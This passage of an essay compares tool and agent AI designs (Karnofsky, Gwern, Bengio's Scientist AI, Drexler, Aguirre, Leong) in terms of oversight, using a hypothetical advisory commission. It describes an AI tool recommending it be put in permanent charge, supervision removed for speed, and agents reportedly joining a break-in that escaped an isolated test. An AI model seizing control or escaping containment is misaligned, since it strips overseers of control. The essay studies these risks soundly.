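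A bounded tool can work this way. "Find the threshold to the nearest thousand tonnes in at most twelve runs" is a specified task, and the program stops when it has finished. It has autonomy over the runs but does not decide whether the threshold is worth finding.

### Why agents might displace tools

The independent writer Gwern Branwen thinks people will not keep AI systems within such limits. His essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, argues that agents will outcompete tools in the market and be more intelligent.

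The market argument is that human supervision limits how fast trading can become. If a supervisor accounts for half the time a trading program takes to act, improving the program can at most double the speed of the whole process. Eventually the cheapest way to speed up trading is to remove the supervisor. Gwern describes a similar change in chess, where for some years a person working with a program could add a great deal. From around 2007, he says, the person's mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

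Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools. A system that can choose its data, decide how long to think and try things out will learn more from the same effort, as in the search for the threshold. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which let it explore positions not found in human games. Gwern adds that an agent can do whatever a tool can, because it can choose just to answer. He accepts that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

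The market argument has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. One reply to Gwern is that tools and agents will specialise, because training on a fixed body of data is still hard to beat for giving a model most of its ability, but companies can build agents on top of models trained that way.

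Neither argument shows that an agent's advice would be wiser. An agent can learn chess, Go and trading from clear results that arrive within hours, but it can't learn from results how much weight the unborn should have, however much it plays against itself.

The argument about speed also looks different for a commission. Suppose its work takes two years, including eighteen months of hearings and discussion. Even perfect tools could not shorten this to less than eighteen months, so a government in a race with others might drop the hearings. But the commissioners may think the hearings are how they come to understand what they are weighing, so dropping them would remove part of the judgment. Gwern gives a good reason to expect this pressure, and a supporter of tools has to answer it with rules or agreements, because better tools would only increase it.

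### A tool that recommends and stops

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the position that Gwern attacks, in a critique of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. In its example, Google Maps compares possible routes, scores them and displays the best, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the best option itself.

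Karnofsky describes both tools and agents as calculating which action would maximise some measure, based on a set of data. The tool then reports the action, its likely effects and the alternatives. He thought even a highly general AI could work this way, because nearly all software already can. Yudkowsky had argued that a powerful system needs goals even to decide how to think. Karnofsky replied that ordinary programs search and plan without wanting anything.

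He also considered who would decide what data to collect. The tool works from fixed data, perhaps with some simple, safe ways to look things up. If more data would help, it reports what it would collect and why, and people decide whether to collect it. They could drop some of these reviews once experience had shown which parts of the process worked as intended. This answers much of the argument from inquiry, since the tool can propose the next study and the commission can approve it. A month spent on approval would add only about 4 per cent to the length of a two-year trial.

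The proposal is much weaker on P. For a driver, P is usually travel time. To define P, the commission would have to decide how much cooling makes up for how much lost rain, and whether consent can outweigh both, which is most of the judgment it has to make. The commissioners could instead ask for the best option under each of several measures, and then argue about the measures.

*Tools want to become agents* raises a different difficulty, which is that the most effective plan for reaching a goal uses every available resource, including the AI system itself. A tool asked for the cheapest way to keep the aircraft flying for fifty years might recommend that the commission put it in permanent charge of the schedule. The commissioners could refuse, but they would have to understand what they were refusing, and the plan would look better on paper than any that left them in control.

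### A scientist without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has led the most developed attempt to build highly capable AI without autonomy. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe three pillars of agency, which are intelligence, affordances (the actions a system can take) and goal-directedness. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they fear, so removing one would prevent most ways of losing control. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to estimate probabilities.

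One part of the system would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use them to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. Several theories would still fit the data from an experiment, so the system would propose further experiments likely to distinguish them. People would run the experiments, and the results would go back into the data. Another copy of the system would screen the proposals for danger.

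So Scientist AI would take over part of the choice of questions. It would rank experiments by information gain, which is how much each should reduce uncertainty about the theories. The value of information in the commission's calculation also depends on the stakes. The fuel price question, at even odds, carries one bit of uncertainty, and the monsoon question, at 30 to 70, carries about 0.88 bits. A system that ranked the two by information gain alone would therefore investigate the price of fuel first. It would avoid this mistake only if somebody had told it which theories mattered or what the stakes were.

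*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the best way to do science is to go looking for information, so a system that isn't allowed to explore will fall behind one that is. It adds that nobody can work out causes from observations without making assumptions or taking actions. The point about causes seems right, but the system that reasons about an experiment doesn't have to be the one that performs it. Climate scientists learned from the eruption of Pinatubo, for example, though nobody planned it as an experiment. The point about speed is stronger in fields where experiments take only hours. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes AI systems, connected to automated laboratories, that propose experiments, run them, process the results and start again. A person who has to approve each round could be the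 slowest part of that cycle.

### What a formal safety case leaves open

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that such a predictor would be unlikely to develop hidden goals. Training would reward it for explaining a fixed set of data and never for what happens after people hear its answers. It would record "somebody claimed X" separately from "X is true", so it could explain what people write without imitating them.

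The main result has the form

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

To define R, Bengio and colleagues sort possible predictors into bands with similar training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C a thousand, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in training would push towards them. They do not claim this is an absolute guarantee, and they propose experiments to test the assumptions.

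Three of the limits they acknowledge matter for the commission. The result does not cover honest mistakes that come from too little data. It does not promise that the system will find moral truth, though the system can record that a certain person said "torture is wrong". And it covers only the predictor. When the wider system needs to act, for instance by searching, separate code that people can inspect takes the action, and the predictor checks the action for danger. Whoever writes that code decides how far the system may choose its own inquiries. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement from Bengio's non-profit, describes agentic extensions as a current research direction.

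Even a predictor with no goals can leave people with a choice about the future. Suppose the forecaster announces that the paying governments will probably withdraw, and each minister, expecting the others to leave, withdraws first. If it had announced that they would probably stay, they might have stayed. In that case both forecasts would have come true, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them. The 2025 design lets people ask what would happen if the system's answer had no effect, which produces a single answer, but to a slightly different question. In the 2026 version, the separate code picks among the self-fulfilling forecasts by criteria that people can inspect. The commissioners should write those criteria themselves, because the choice of forecast here determines what happens.

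### General ability from many services

Wise advice also needs broad knowledge somewhere, as the case of the river treaty showed, though not necessarily within a single mind or machine.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed a way to get general ability from specialised parts. He observed that AI systems perform tasks and that the research and development that produces them is itself a collection of tasks, so AI systems can gradually take it over. Suppose the commission needs a tool that reads handwritten Bengali land registers, and none exists. One service could gather examples, another could train a reader and a third could test it. The commission would get its tool without anyone building a system that does everything. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services. In his slides for a talk that year, *The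 Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he wrote that automating the development of services is itself general intelligence.

These services closely resemble bounded tools. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) describes each as producing bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time, possibly with superhuman skill at its own task. The EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes Drexler's view that agents are one class of product, not a necessary engine of progress.

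In an exchange with Drexler about a later version of the idea, Soares predicted that if a system were split into services, either the services would lack what is central to intelligence and be of little use, or one of them would be generally intelligent enough to pose all the original dangers. Language models give both Soares and Drexler some support. A single model now does work that would once have needed hundreds of separate systems, which is closer to what Soares expected. But people mostly use these models through separate requests and products, much as Drexler described. Four years after his report, Drexler thought its abstract picture fitted reality well, although the technology had diverged from anything he had anticipated.

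*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) argues that people's intuitions about intelligence come from having known only intelligences produced by biological evolution, and that AI differs. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026), presents Drexler's recent work as a case for institutions that direct many AI systems. That leaves the commission, or some body like it, to decide which services to order. The services can build whatever tool the commissioners describe, but somebody still has to realise that they need one that reads land registers.

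### When narrowness is a rule

Leading models in 2026 are already general, so the commission's summariser, forecaster and critic are likely to be one model with three sets of instructions. Each is a tool because of how people run it. The model's breadth can help it find connections across fields, such as the one between the treaty and the rain.

But it is easier to remove a limit on how a system is used than to give it an ability it lacks. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could turn even Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal, then carrying out the answers. A short program could do the same. They suggest that developers could use a general model to train narrow ones that lack expert knowledge of hacking and persuasion. A narrow model could still be superhuman in its own field, but it might advise the commission poorly, because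 much of what helps a system persuade ministers also helps it predict what they will do.

In his 2025 essay, Anthony Aguirre reads "AGI" as autonomous general intelligence and asks governments to prevent systems that are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence all at once. Systems strong in only one or two would face lighter rules. A very capable general model that answered the commission's requests and then stopped would be acceptable, as would an autonomous car. Since a general model needs only some extra software to gain autonomy, such a rule would have to cover that software and the people running it as well as the model.

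The commission would lose little under Aguirre's limit if wise advice needs generality but not autonomy. It would lose more if inquiry goes best when a system works alone for months, following each finding to the next question. Kirgis and colleagues' research agents did not show an advantage from working alone, since they kept going in a poor direction when nobody was there to stop them.

### Whether an adviser must be wiser than the people it advises

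An adviser can help without being better than the person it advises. Suppose a commissioner misses one serious fault in five when she reads a draft, and a critic misses two in five. If their misses are independent, they both miss only 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 per cent of serious faults, so the critic catches three in five of the faults she misses, despite being the weaker reader.

Superhuman ability could help more, for example by finding an option that nobody has thought of. If the commissioners can see the merit of a short trial with a fixed end once it is described, they do not need to be as inventive as the system that suggested it. The case is harder when they cannot see the merit of the advice even after hearing it. An adviser might recommend refusing the programme because of its effect on cooperation between states eighty years later, for reasons that run to thousands of steps. The commissioners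 would have to accept this advice on trust, or reject it and perhaps lose the benefit of the adviser's ability.

A long record could justify trust if people knew which past decisions had been right. Suppose the commission's own choices are right 60 per cent of the time and the adviser's 70 per cent. It would take about 350 scored decisions from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance. No commission makes that many decisions like this one. It could use smaller decisions of other kinds, but the particle programme lies far outside anybody's experience, so a good record on smaller matters may not show that the adviser would be right about it.

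Chris Leong, who came third in the essay competition on automating wisdom, compared four ways to build a wise adviser, which AI Impacts summarises. They differ in who has to recognise wisdom, and when:

- Imitation learning trains a system on people whom the developer considers wise. The developer has to recognise wisdom beforehand, in people. An imitator could still surpass its models, since it can run as many copies and exchange information quickly.
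- What Leong calls the direct approach optimises a system on human demonstrations and feedback. The people giving feedback have to recognise wisdom in each answer, so the system may learn to sound wise to them.
- The principled approach first works out what wisdom is and then builds a system that advises on those principles. This needs a theory that philosophers do not yet have.
- The scattergun approach shows decision-makers a range of wise principles and anecdotes from a fixed set and hopes that some will help. Only this approach fits a bounded tool easily, and it leaves people to see which principle suits the case.

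Leong's original submission argued for imitation. One judge, Linh Chi Nguyen, was not convinced by this argument and found the submission's comparison of rival proposals more valuable. Bradford Saad nominated the entry for a top prize because it weighed those proposals and their obstacles with unusual care.

Leong also proposed that people aim for a wisdom explosion, named after the intelligence explosion, in which each improvement to AI systems helps them make further improvements. He argues that a similar process for wisdom is plausible and looks like a good thing to develop before more dangerous abilities.

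Gains in wisdom are harder to test than gains in programming skill. Developers can check whether a model has become better at programming by running its programs. In a wisdom explosion, each round needs some way to tell that the new adviser is wiser than the old one. If the old adviser judges this, its blind spots can pass into every later round, and if people judge it, progress goes only as far as they can recognise. Progress might go further if good advice also made people better at recognising good advice, and so at choosing the next adviser. People would need time to learn between rounds, and they would have a reason to prefer advisers that show their reasoning. Carlsmith's concern that advisers must reason about new questions as people would also applies here, since a system that applied the concept of wisdom to new questions in its own way could improve steadily by a standard that nobody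 else shared.

### Who set the questions in 2026

Some evidence about who chooses the questions comes from AI companies. OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security (September 2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that over half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

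This shows that a division of labour like the commission's exists at a company with strong reasons to automate more. It does not show that the division is necessary or will last, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The statement is also the company's own account, and people can nominally set priorities while choosing from a list that an AI system wrote. Limits on what agents may do are not secure either. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to be isolated.

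The positions differ less over whether AI systems should be capable than over which parts of the judgment stay with people.

| Position | What the AI system would do | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool | Score options on a chosen measure and suggest data to collect | The measure, approval of new data collection, and the action itself |
| Scientist AI (Bengio and colleagues) | Explain data, estimate probabilities and propose informative experiments | The questions and stakes, running the experiments, and the criteria for self-fulfilling forecasts |
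| Gwern's agents | Choose their own data, inquiries and actions | The original goal, and supervision that competition tends to remove |
| Drexler's services | Perform any task that somebody specifies, including building new services | Deciding which services to order and what to do with the results |
| Aguirre's limits | Anything that does not combine strong autonomy, generality and intelligence | Long-term choices that would otherwise go to a system with all three |
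| Leong's wise advisers | Advise on the decision itself | Recognising wisdom in the people, answers or principles that shape the adviser, and deciding whether to follow it |
| OpenAI's research intern | Well-defined research tasks that would take a person a few days | Research priorities, direction and frequent help |
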